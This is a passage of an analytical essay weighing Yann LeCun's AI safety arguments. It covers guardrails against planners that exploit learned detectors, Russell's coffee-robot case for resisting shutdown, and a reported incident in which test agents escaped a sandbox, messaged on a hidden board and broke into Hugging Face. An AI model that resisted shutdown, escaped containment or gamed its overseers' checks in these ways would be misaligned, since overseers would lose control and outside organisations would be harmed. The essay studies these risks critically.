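LeCun's design has an advantage over fine-tuning, which an unusual prompt can defeat. A request sets the task cost, and the software separately computes G from each plan's predicted result. A cleverly worded request can therefore change what the system tries to do without changing G.

The design guarantees only that the system carries out the plan with the lowest computed cost among those it examined. This keeps people safe only if the world model predicts the harm and G gives the predicted state a cost high enough to outweigh whatever the harmful plan gains on the task.

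In the coffee robot example, a penalty of 10 points protected the laptop because the shortcut across it saved only 3 points. If the shortcut had saved 50 points, the robot would have taken it. Engineers can avoid this by treating a guardrail as a constraint and rejecting any plan whose G is above a limit, however well it does on the task. LeCun's February post describes guardrails as constraints.

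But the world is partly unpredictable, and almost any plan that moves a robot arm near people has some chance of injuring one of them. If the guardrail allowed no risk of injury, the robot would never move. Engineers therefore have to choose an acceptable probability of harm, and the world model has to estimate small probabilities well.

### Detecting harm in a learned representation

Some guardrails need no learning. For example, software can read the force on a motor directly from a sensor and stop the arm if the force exceeds a fixed value. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the machine and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints as examples of what the intrinsic cost would penalise.

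The rule about the kitchen knife is harder to implement, because the software has to determine whether a person is near the arm. G's input is an embedding that the perception module learned to produce, and no engineer decided what each number in it means. Someone therefore has to train a detector on labelled examples, much as researchers trained probes to read the Othello board from a network's activations.

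The simplest Othello probe correctly classified 99.6 per cent of squares, which is encouraging. But each square has only three possible states, and software can compute the right label for every example. Examples of submission or empathy are much harder to label. If a robot suggests a plan and its owner agrees, whoever labels the example has to judge whether the robot informed the owner or manipulated him.

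Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero's proof that embeddings can recover the true variables behind an image would help engineers write the physical rules. Where its conditions hold, a set of labelled examples would be enough to identify which combinations of the embedding's numbers give a person's position and the arm's speed. Engineers could then write the knife rule as an ordinary formula. The proof does not provide a similar way to write a formula for distress or consent.

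A fixed detector may also stop working correctly if the rest of the system keeps learning. Steven Byrnes, who works on how to give such systems safe motivations, raised this problem in the comments under his critique of LeCun's design, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). The intrinsic cost never changes, but the representation it reads may change as the world model learns, so a combination of numbers that used to mean "person near the arm" could mean something else. The V-JEPA 2 team avoided this problem by freezing its encoder before training the robot's predictor. One commenter suggested updating the world model and the cost together, only between versions and slowly enough for people to check the result. That seems workable, but the system would then learn little between versions, and LeCun wants machines that learn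 continually.

### Fixed terms and adjustable weights

LeCun wrote in a 2022 paper that the intrinsic cost must be immutable, so that neither learning nor outside modification can change it, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But in the same paper, the configurator sets the weight on each term of that cost. Suppose the configurator cuts the weight on the coffee robot's guardrail to a quarter. The penalty for crossing the laptop falls from 10 points to 2.5, and the straight route scores 5.5 against 6 for the detour. The robot then crosses the laptop, even though nobody has altered the guardrail term itself.

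If engineers trained the configurator by rewarding it for completing tasks, it could also learn to reduce the weight of any term that got in the way.

Preventing the configurator from changing the guardrails' weights would work for some rules, but others have to vary with the situation. For example, LeCun lists handling dangerous tools as something that should carry a high cost, yet a cooking robot has to hold a knife. Some part of the system must determine when an exception applies, and the guardrail is only as reliable as that part.

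In LeCun's design, the critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost, is trained rather than hardwired. The fixed terms score only the states within the planner's horizon. Suppose the coffee robot plans three actions ahead and leaves the cup at the edge of the tray, where it tips over an hour later. None of the three predicted states contains a spill, so only the critic could count the later accident against the plan, and only if it had learned from similar accidents. Serious accidents are, one hopes, very rare in its records, so the critic has the least to learn from where mistakes do the most harm. In the design's reactive mode, even the fixed terms play no direct part in the choice of action.

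### How search finds the gaps

Suppose a planner examines 1,000 plans, 100 of them harmful, and the guardrail has an independent 1 per cent chance of missing each harmful plan. The chance that it catches all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, so at least one gets through about 63 per cent of the time. If the harmful plans are shortcuts that do better on the task than any safe plan, the planner will choose one that got through.

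If the system instead picked at random from the plans that passed the guardrail, it would choose a harmful one only about once in 900 decisions. With the same guardrail, a planner that searches for the best score chooses a harmful plan more than 500 times as often. The table gives the chance that at least one harmful plan gets through, assuming the guardrail's misses are independent.

| Harmful plans examined | Guardrail misses 1% | Guardrail misses 0.1% | Guardrail misses 0.01% |
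|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

Real misses probably aren't independent. If all 100 harmful plans relied on the same flaw, they would pass or fail together, and the chance that any got through would drop from 63 to 1 per cent. Using several detectors is probably the best engineering reply to the problem. Two detectors that each miss 1 per cent of harmful plans, with unrelated errors, together miss 0.01 per cent, which lowers the chance for 100 plans from 63 to about 1 per cent. But detectors trained on similar examples may well make similar mistakes.

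On the other hand, LeCun's planner would both sample plans and calculate how to change each action to reduce the total cost, including G. People who attack image classifiers use the same kind of calculation to make adversarial examples, pictures altered slightly so that a network mislabels them. The planner can reduce G by making a plan safer or by changing it so that the detector misjudges it, and the calculation doesn't distinguish the two.

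Researchers have seen planners exploit errors in learned models for years. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) reports an experiment in which a network was trained to predict the behaviour of a chemical reactor with three valves, using data from a conventional controller. Software then searched for the valve movements that gave the best predicted result. It proposed abrupt movements, and the reactor behaved very differently from the prediction. The paper describes planning as "effectively an adversarial attack" on the system's own model.

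World models that predict in an abstract representation have the same weakness. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that the search pushes the model into states it rarely or never saw in training, where its predictions are poor, and that even small errors grow as the planner looks further ahead. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example* (2026) tested published models with two sampling-based planners, including the type V-JEPA 2-AC used. Both sometimes chose adversarial plans, which succeed only according to the model, and the world models couldn't identify these plans as bad. Limiting the size of the actions removed only some of these plans.

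An accurate world model may not be enough to prevent this. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a case where the model ranks one plan above another that is actually better. Researchers usually judge a world model by the accuracy of its predictions or how often it helps complete a task. A model could do well on both measures and still rank a few plans in the wrong order, and a planner searching for the highest-ranked plan is likely to find them.

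In these experiments, the planners exploited errors in the learned models' predictions, and usually failed at the task as a result. This is indirect evidence about guardrails, but a guardrail that relies on a trained detector is also a learned model that the planner searches against, so it would be surprising if the planner could not exploit its errors too.

Several methods partly address this problem. The 2019 researchers added a penalty for plans unlike those in the training data. Another method, MOReL, treats any step the model is unsure about as if it led to a bad outcome. A newer check tries to infer each action from the predicted states before and after it. If the inferred action doesn't match the planned one, the plan may make no physical sense.

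In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun said that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their predictions are. When they are unsure what an action will do, he said, they should take it, observe the result and correct their model, as infants do when they throw toys from a high chair. A cautious planner would avoid the action for the same reason. Engineers could let a system explore in a laboratory and make it cautious elsewhere, but then it would learn only what it could in the laboratory. Byrnes similarly thinks that penalising unfamiliar plans would cripple a system's ability to do research.

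### What goes into the intrinsic cost

Byrnes argues that LeCun's paper leaves out the hardest part of the design, the code for the intrinsic cost. LeCun's suggestions include terms for pain, hunger (a low battery) and curiosity. Byrnes points out that each would give a capable system a reason to take control of its situation. If the system predicts that people might not recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by persuading them to, or by arranging to recharge without permission.

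Engineers could remove those three terms, but Byrnes thinks this wouldn't solve the problem. A system may need curiosity to learn at all. A useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, also gives a system reasons to stay switched on and gather resources.

LeCun's social terms are supposed to counteract this. He describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how engineers might build them. In his version, people score each frame of video from the robot's cameras from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers train a network to predict a weighted average of these scores, then freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. Byrnes imagines a system that straps people to beds and keeps them supplied with heroin so that they thank it repeatedly. The network might give that scene a nearly perfect score.

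The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any the labellers saw, and the critic has to predict the scores of plans unlike any the system has tried. In both cases, the planner searches for unusually high scores, and some scores will be unusually high because they are wrong. In another of Byrnes's examples, a system edits videos of happy people and finds that an odd texture greatly raises the network's score. This is harmless until somebody wants to switch off the video, which the system would have a reason to prevent.

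Some of this depends on Byrnes's guesses about LeCun's plan. A commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would read the system's internal state, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might reduce the first problem but could make labelling much harder, because the labellers would have to judge states that nobody can interpret. LeCun could also add a rule against restraining people, which would deal with the heroin example, but someone would have to think of each such rule in advance or notice the gap after the system has used it.

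The scenarios also assume a system that can plan over weeks and predict how people will react. V-JEPA 2-AC planned its movements only a few seconds ahead, and its tasks did not involve outwitting anyone. Byrnes's argument therefore applies to the machines LeCun hopes to build eventually, but only weakly to those his former colleagues have built so far.

Byrnes thinks the problem probably has a solution, since human brains somehow produce kindness. He sees one advantage in LeCun's kind of design, because engineers know which part is the world model and which is the critic and can work on each directly. But he wants researchers to solve the problem before they make the rest of the design work. Otherwise, he fears, they may publish a method for building capable machines that don't care about people before anyone knows how to make such machines care.

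### The coffee robot and the off switch

In 2019, LeCun posted his essay with Zador on Facebook, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, disputed it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange. Instrumental convergence is the critics' argument that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to seek power.

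Russell described a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 point and the chance of being switched off is 2 per cent, the robot's expected reward is 0.98 points if it leaves the person alone and 1 point if it presses the button, so it presses. It does the same for any chance of shutdown above zero, even though nobody has given it a desire to survive or to dominate.

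LeCun answered that once the robot has delivered the coffee it has no further reason to protect itself, and that nobody would be stupid enough to build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. He compared doing so to building cars without brakes. He is right in Russell's toy problem, where a penalty of more than 0.02 points for pressing the button makes leaving the person alone the better choice.

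He also argued that such secondary goals are much weaker than built-in drives. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans try to dominate? The toy problem supports him on this point too, since disabling the person is worth only 0.02 points, compared with 1 for the coffee.

But the benefit of avoiding shutdown grows with how much the system still has to gain. Suppose the robot will fetch a cup every day for ten years, and there is a 2 per cent chance that someone will switch it off for good at the start. Preventing that is worth 2 per cent of 3,650 cups, or 73 points, so the penalty that was ample for one cup is far too small. LeCun's design resembles this second case. He wrote in 2022 that the system's ultimate goal is to keep its intrinsic cost low over the long run, and that goal continues after any single task is done.

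A penalty also has to cover every way of avoiding shutdown. Zador objected that a robot had many alternatives to killing people, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he wanted to prevent that too. A penalty for hurting people wouldn't cover the force field, hiding, or persuading the owner that the switch was broken. Engineers could penalise anything that makes it harder for people to switch the system off, but the system would need a detector for that, with the same weaknesses as any other.

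Russell showed that resisting shutdown can be the best plan, but Zador doubted that it often would be. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner argues that the participants talked past one another and should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is optimal. Neither side estimated that probability.

LeCun also said in the exchange that current AI systems were trained in advance to optimise an objective and then carried out their task without regard to it, so they could not depart from their original behaviour. He added that nobody had a good design for an autonomous machine that invents new strategies to meet an objective in the real world. Three years later, he published a proposal for such a machine. Russell's argument applies more directly to that design than to the systems of 2019, which weakens LeCun's point.

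### Laws, turbojets and police machines

LeCun thinks people have long experience of correcting bad objectives. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws penalise adults who harm others and restrain corporations, which he counts as superhuman entities. He expects machines to be easier to correct, because engineers can change their objectives directly. His example was Facebook, which stopped maximising clicks and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion.

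Russell thought the example supported his own argument, since Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. He added that fossil-fuel companies had foreseen global warming decades earlier and campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon. LeCun conceded that the control of corporations and governments sometimes fails, and called such failures a more immediate existential threat than AI.

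By the end, LeCun accepted that no one can predict all the effects of an objective, and concluded that people must be able to update it whenever bad effects appear. In his view, the remaining disagreement was about the risk of building something very powerful whose objective people can't change. That risk is harder to dismiss because his 2022 paper makes the intrinsic cost unmodifiable, to stop it drifting, and because a system that plans to minimise its present cost has a reason to prevent changes to it, just as the coffee robot has a reason to avoid being switched off. For the manufacturer to remain able to correct the system, a guardrail has to protect that ability too.

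Bengio suspected that part of the dispute was about how much risk to accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the objectives right, but Russell would not. He also worried that as systems grow more powerful, a flaw in their objectives becomes easier to exploit, does more damage and leaves less time to react.

LeCun replies to such worries that engineers will learn as they go, as they did with turbojets. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* (2023) quotes him as saying that getting AI safety slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but won't wipe out humanity. He admits the work won't be easy, and objects mainly to people calling the problem unsolvable before anyone has a credible design.

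Engineers can improve planners through the kind of iterative refinement LeCun describes. *Closing the Train-Test Gap* proposes running the planner, finding out where its plans lead, and training the world model on the corrected results. Engineers can do this in a simulator without hurting anyone.

The turbojet analogy is weaker for guardrails, because a turbojet doesn't search for gaps in its safety rules. A guardrail that misses 0.01 per cent of harmful plans fails in about one decision in 1,000 if the planner examines ten harmful plans per decision. If a better planner examines 1,000, the same guardrail fails in nearly one decision in ten. A good safety record with one planner is poor evidence that the next will be safe, so engineers would have to repeat their tests each time they improved the search. They would also have to notice the failures, which is harder when a robot misleads its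 owner than when it drops a cup.

If guardrails fail, LeCun would rely on other machines for protection. He argued in 2019 that a second machine built only to neutralise a rogue one would always win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. He later compared these defenders to police with jurisdiction only over AI systems. Bengio understood Russell to fear that the defenders might leave people worse off, since they would carry weapons and their own objectives could be faulty.

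LeCun also proposed that if AI systems became clever enough to defeat people's attempts to set their objectives, equally powerful AI systems could set them instead. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real images from those made by another network. Bengio doubted this proposal too, replying that such judges tend to be biased. If engineers stop training the discriminator but keep optimising the other network against it, that network ends up producing only the kind of image the discriminator happens to score highest. This is the same failure as a planner exploiting a fixed guardrail.

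A separate defender has one advantage over a cost term inside the planner. The planner can calculate exactly how to lower its own G, but it can't do this with a defender whose parameters it can't access. It could still learn from repeated rejections, but more slowly.

Bengio now proposes something similar. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he argues for AI that tries to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. He wants to use it to monitor systems that do act and to block their dangerous plans. LeCun objected in February 2026 that no system can do anything useful without an objective. But his own world model, too, only predicts what would happen, and leaves the choice of action to the planner. An independently trained copy of such a model could check a planner's proposals before the machine acted. It would catch some errors the planner's own model had missed,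 as long as the two hadn't learned the same mistakes.

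## Does dangerous capability require human-level intelligence?

Nobody has yet built a machine with the guardrails LeCun describes, so they offer no protection from the language models that people use now. He thinks those models are too limited to cause a catastrophe anyway. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Language models will not reach human-level intelligence.
2. Only a system with at least human-level intelligence can cause a catastrophe.
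3. Therefore language models will not cause a catastrophe.

LeCun argues at length that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, but he almost never states the second step of his argument, that dangerous capability requires it. His points about compounding errors, world models, planning and memory all concern the first step, so a reader could accept them all and still reject the conclusion.

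The second step is doubtful because LeCun's standard for human-level intelligence is broad. A system that can't clear a dinner table falls short of it, however good the system is at everything else. But harmful projects don't require the full range of human abilities. Breaking into a bank's computers, for example, doesn't require being able to clear a table. The second step would be true only if every way of causing a catastrophe required nearly all human abilities, or if nobody were willing to supply the ones a machine lacked.

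LeCun's own view of specialised machines counts against the idea that dangerous capability requires human-level intelligence. He expected specialised defenders to beat a rogue general system, and a machine specialised in attack would have the same advantage.

### Three routes to harm

Someone can misuse a model that has only one strong ability. They supply the goal, strategy, money and physical labor, and use the model for the part they can't do themselves. The model doesn't need to be general, although a more general one would help with more of what they can't do. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to undo that training.

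An agent can also go beyond its instructions while pursuing a goal someone gave it. This takes a broader range of abilities, because the agent has to work out its own steps and recover from failures. How much broader depends on the size of the harm. Computing skill alone is enough to damage a company's systems. To keep control of something important while people try to take it back, an agent would also have to deceive them, obtain money and hardware, and anticipate what they will do.

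Unreliable software can cause widespread harm without being intelligent if people depend on it heavily. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Language models could cause similar failures if many institutions gave the same model important work, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If LeCun is right that language models can't foresee the results of their actions, this danger is greater, because that would make them less reliable.

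General ability is clearly necessary only for an agent that causes harm on a very large scale by itself. LeCun's hidden premise is therefore most plausible for a machine takeover, the scenario he usually discusses, and much less plausible for the other ways a language model might contribute to a disaster.

### Breaking into computer networks

Most of the public evidence about strong but narrow abilities concerns computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours.

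In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the model also completed a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In December, AISI published results from a harder network, Zero Energy.

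| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none (average of 16 steps out of 32) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 (average of 22 steps) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
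| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | every completed run |

LeCun's formula for compounding errors gives a rough estimate of how reliability per step changed between the two versions of Mythos Preview. If all 32 steps were equally likely to succeed, 3 successes in 10 would imply that about 3.7 per cent of steps fail, and 6 in 10 would imply about 1.6 per cent. So a small gain in reliability per step doubled the rate of complete attacks. An attacker can also try more than once, and at 3 in 10, five attempts would include at least one success about 83 per cent of the time, provided that the failed ones didn't alert anybody.

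The network in The Last Ones had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI built Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps to be more realistic. It had automated protection against intruders and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models found routes its designers hadn't intended. The network took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened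 cyber range* (2026).

AISI's technical report describes the models testing hypotheses about the network, combining what they learned from different machines, and building or repairing their own tools. Such experiments can replace much of the foresight that LeCun says language models lack.

The test still left out several defences. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders responded to the attack. The machines lacked the latest security updates, and one important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security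 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

OpenAI had already classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in a test of 20 serious flaws in a browser component, all disclosed since June, the model also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. The company has a commercial interest in its model looking powerful, but the classification also led it to strengthen its protections against misuse.

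Irregular, an outside evaluator, was a little more cautious. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* judged that people could use the model to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model's attacks did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks and 52 per cent on evasion (avoiding detection), compared with 94 and 51 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To stay hidden, an intruder has to anticipate what defenders will notice, so the lack of progress on evasion fits LeCun's view that these models foresee consequences poorly, though one score is weak evidence.

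These results don't depend on whether a model understands how objects fall as well as a cat does. OpenAI's classification covers a single domain, and the model could reach that level while lacking most of what LeCun counts as intelligence.

### Biology and persuasion

The evidence from biology is more favourable to LeCun. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent on AISI's biology questions and 48 per cent on its chemistry questions. Leading models have far surpassed them in biology and are catching up in chemistry. But AISI cautions that knowledge alone doesn't make a model as helpful in a laboratory as a trained researcher. It therefore also tests whether models can write laboratory procedures and troubleshoot experiments, and it has seen considerable progress at both.

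In a randomised trial with 153 beginners, published in February 2026, language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve participants' laboratory work. LeCun would expect this result, because he thinks text teaches little about handling physical things.

However, the trial was small. If it had two equal groups and a model doubled the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, the trial would have had only about a 40 per cent chance of producing a statistically significant result. It is therefore evidence against a very large effect but provides little evidence about a moderate one. Nobody has published a comparable trial with models from 2026.

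The user could also be a well-funded group rather than a beginner. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. A well-funded group already has skilled staff and laboratories, so it can use knowledge that would be useless to a beginner. LeCun's argument about physical skill therefore applies much less to such a group than to a beginner.

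Persuasion requires no physical skill. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Persuading a stranger to give to charity is very different from persuading an official to break the law, and people can learn to distrust messages from machines. Still, a system that persuades people well can get them to do things it can't do itself.

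### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, reported a break-in by an AI system. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. They had escaped from a supposedly sealed-off environment where OpenAI was testing their ability to attack computer systems.

OpenAI asked two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they weren't supposed to have. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which about 700 joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face or given them the goal of harming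 it.

OpenAI asked independent investigators to analyse only the events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that OpenAI itself traced the behaviour back to May. Outsiders therefore examined the attack itself, but the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI for how the behaviour arose.

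At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests. OpenAI's agents had got into the systems of other companies besides Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

LeCun told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable" and that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He blamed the sandboxes and the labs' poor understanding of cybersecurity.

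Independent experts have said much the same. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, went further in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, arguing that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident and that talk of autonomous machines helps OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful.

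OpenAI's own report partly supports them. Weeks before the attack, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. A more careful company would probably have stopped the attack.

But OpenAI concluded that the failure was as much about alignment (how well a system's behaviour matches what its makers intend) as about security. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the outside investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a "major warning shot".

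The two sides disagree partly about what "asked" means. OpenAI asked its agents to do well on a test, not to break into another company. Anyone who asked an employee to do well on a test would assume that crime was out of bounds. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* makes this point in response to attempts to play down the incident. The agents pursued the literal task by means that the people who set it would have rejected, which researchers have long called misalignment.

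LeCun's explanation of the attack on Hugging Face is therefore close to what Russell warned him about in 2019 with the example of the coffee robot. The agents pursued a harmless goal by harmful means, and OpenAI's safeguards failed to prevent the attack. The harm was small enough to repair, but Russell was concerned with why a machine would cause harm, and LeCun's explanation agrees with his.

### Where LeCun's reading leaves the danger

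If LeCun is right that bad sandboxes caused the incidents, the danger depends on how well people contain their agents, and he says the companies doing this lack a basic grasp of security. An OpenAI safety researcher whom Forlini cites made the same criticism in September and called this failing one of the main reasons AI may cause "great harm to the world". LeCun and the researcher agree on the cause but draw opposite conclusions about how much to worry.

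Better sandboxes would also help only with tests. Companies sell agents to work with email, files, payment systems and the web, and an agent in a sealed environment can't answer a customer's messages. Once an agent is in use, safety depends on its permissions, on people watching what it does, and on its own tendency to stay within bounds. LeCun's explanation covers only the first two.

If 1,000 organisations ran capable agents and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of containing them for a year, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only about 37 per cent. Most failures would be minor, and organisations would learn from one another's mistakes. A failure is preventable if a careful organisation could avoid it, but the danger comes from the least careful organisation.

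LeCun's other remarks make containment more important. In the lecture that Brown University reported, he called acting without foresight "a very bad way to produce an action" and possibly dangerous. If he is right, an agent can't be trusted to notice that it is about to do damage, so people have to anticipate the damage for it. A stronger agent would reach more systems without getting any better at foreseeing damage. His low opinion of language models is a reason to limit what people connect them to, and gives little support to having "zero concerns".

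Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of language models, does draw that conclusion. After news of another incident at Anthropic in October, he compared agents to cars with defective brakes and called for their withdrawal until someone can fix them, in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus and LeCun both think language models are badly flawed, but Marcus is alarmed by flaws that LeCun takes as a sign that the systems are too weak to matter.

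Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, develops LeCun's reading further. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she argues that a program's only purposes are those that result from its developers' choices, so an incident like this is evidence of inadequate testing and containment. In the same article, Bengio took the incident as a real case of the cheating and deception that researchers had been finding in controlled tests.

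Dignum still treats the danger as urgent, and she wants mandatory testing before release, duties to report incidents, and legal liability for foreseeable harm. She holds the company responsible rather than the machine. LeCun agrees with her about responsibility, but he fears regulatory capture. His fear is reasonable, though someone who blames the incidents on careless companies still has to explain what would make those companies careful.

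### The best defence of the premise

LeCun's defenders can point out that none of this comes close to a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack killed nobody, and Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the cause. The Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department recently suffered attacks in which people used AI, according to The Jakarta Post, and all three are still operating. The CrowdStrike failure cost a great deal of money and was mostly over within days. Societies recover from most computer failures, so anyone who warns of mass death has to explain how a break-in would lead to it.

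Defenders also benefit from these abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious software flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview. The number was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Epoch AI acknowledges that increased spending may explain much of the rise, but the organisations can fix the flaws either way. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that frontier models did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using models to look for weaknesses in the institute's own systems, and Hugging Face used an open-weight model to work out what had happened to the company.

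Sceptics also note that GPT-5.5, which was about as good as the early version of Mythos Preview on many security tests, was released without causing a disaster. This is a fair argument against alarm over any single release, but it doesn't show what will happen as abilities grow. Epoch AI expects that wide access to the strongest models would force organisations to fix flaws much faster or suffer many more successful attacks. Haigh now advises fixing them within hours instead of days, but many hospitals and factories run old equipment that nobody can update.

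The advantage to defenders is also specific to software. A company can fix a program and distribute the update everywhere overnight, whereas developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone takes months at best. A pathogen also spreads without further help from whoever released it, while a network intruder has to keep working to extend the damage. A modest amount of help from a model could therefore matter most in biology, although the evidence that models provide such help is weakest there.

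LeCun's reply is strongest on extinction and the lasting loss of human control. These scenarios usually assume a system that can pursue a plan for months, obtain resources, hide its intentions and adapt when people fight back. People would shut down data centres, cut network connections and change their tactics, and a system that was brilliant at finding software flaws but poor at everything else would soon lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts chaired by Bengio, concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Bengio worries about these outcomes far more than LeCun does, so their agreement that current systems fall short carries some weight.

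The report came out before Mythos Preview and the summer's incidents, but later evidence hasn't overturned its conclusion. METR's November assessment found that models were still weak at work that needs judgement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated in large numbers, but they did so for only days, during a test, and without a plan to keep what they had gained.

This defence supports a narrower premise than LeCun needs. A takeover would require broad strategic ability, including planning, deception and an understanding of how people and institutions react, but not everything people can learn. A system could have that ability and still be unable to drive a car or load a dishwasher, so it would fall short of human-level intelligence in LeCun's sense. It could pay or persuade people to do the physical work. Evidence that models handle objects badly is therefore weak reassurance about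 takeover, and evidence about their strategic judgement is much more relevant.

The defence also barely applies to misuse, because there a person supplies the strategy. A group with a plan, money and trained staff may lack only one ability. A model could provide it, and so enable the group to cause mass death, without being intelligent in any general sense. How likely this is depends on whether such groups exist and how much a model helps them. LeCun's objections to language models don't address either question.

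Testing agents against people who notice and respond to attacks would give more direct evidence of strategic ability. In April, AISI said it planned to test models on networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy had automated protection, but no person or AI system was responding to the intruder.

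## Did the argument justify releasing Llama's weights?

LeCun's low opinion of language models had practical consequences while he worked at Meta. From 2023 the company published the weights of its Llama models, so that anyone could download, run and modify them, and LeCun became the policy's best-known defender. If language models are too limited to be dangerous, publishing their weights does little harm.

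On 19 September 2023, LeCun made the case to the US Senate's intelligence committee. In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he said that even the most powerful systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence" and had limited ability to reason. He illustrated this with his usual example of a child clearing the dinner table.

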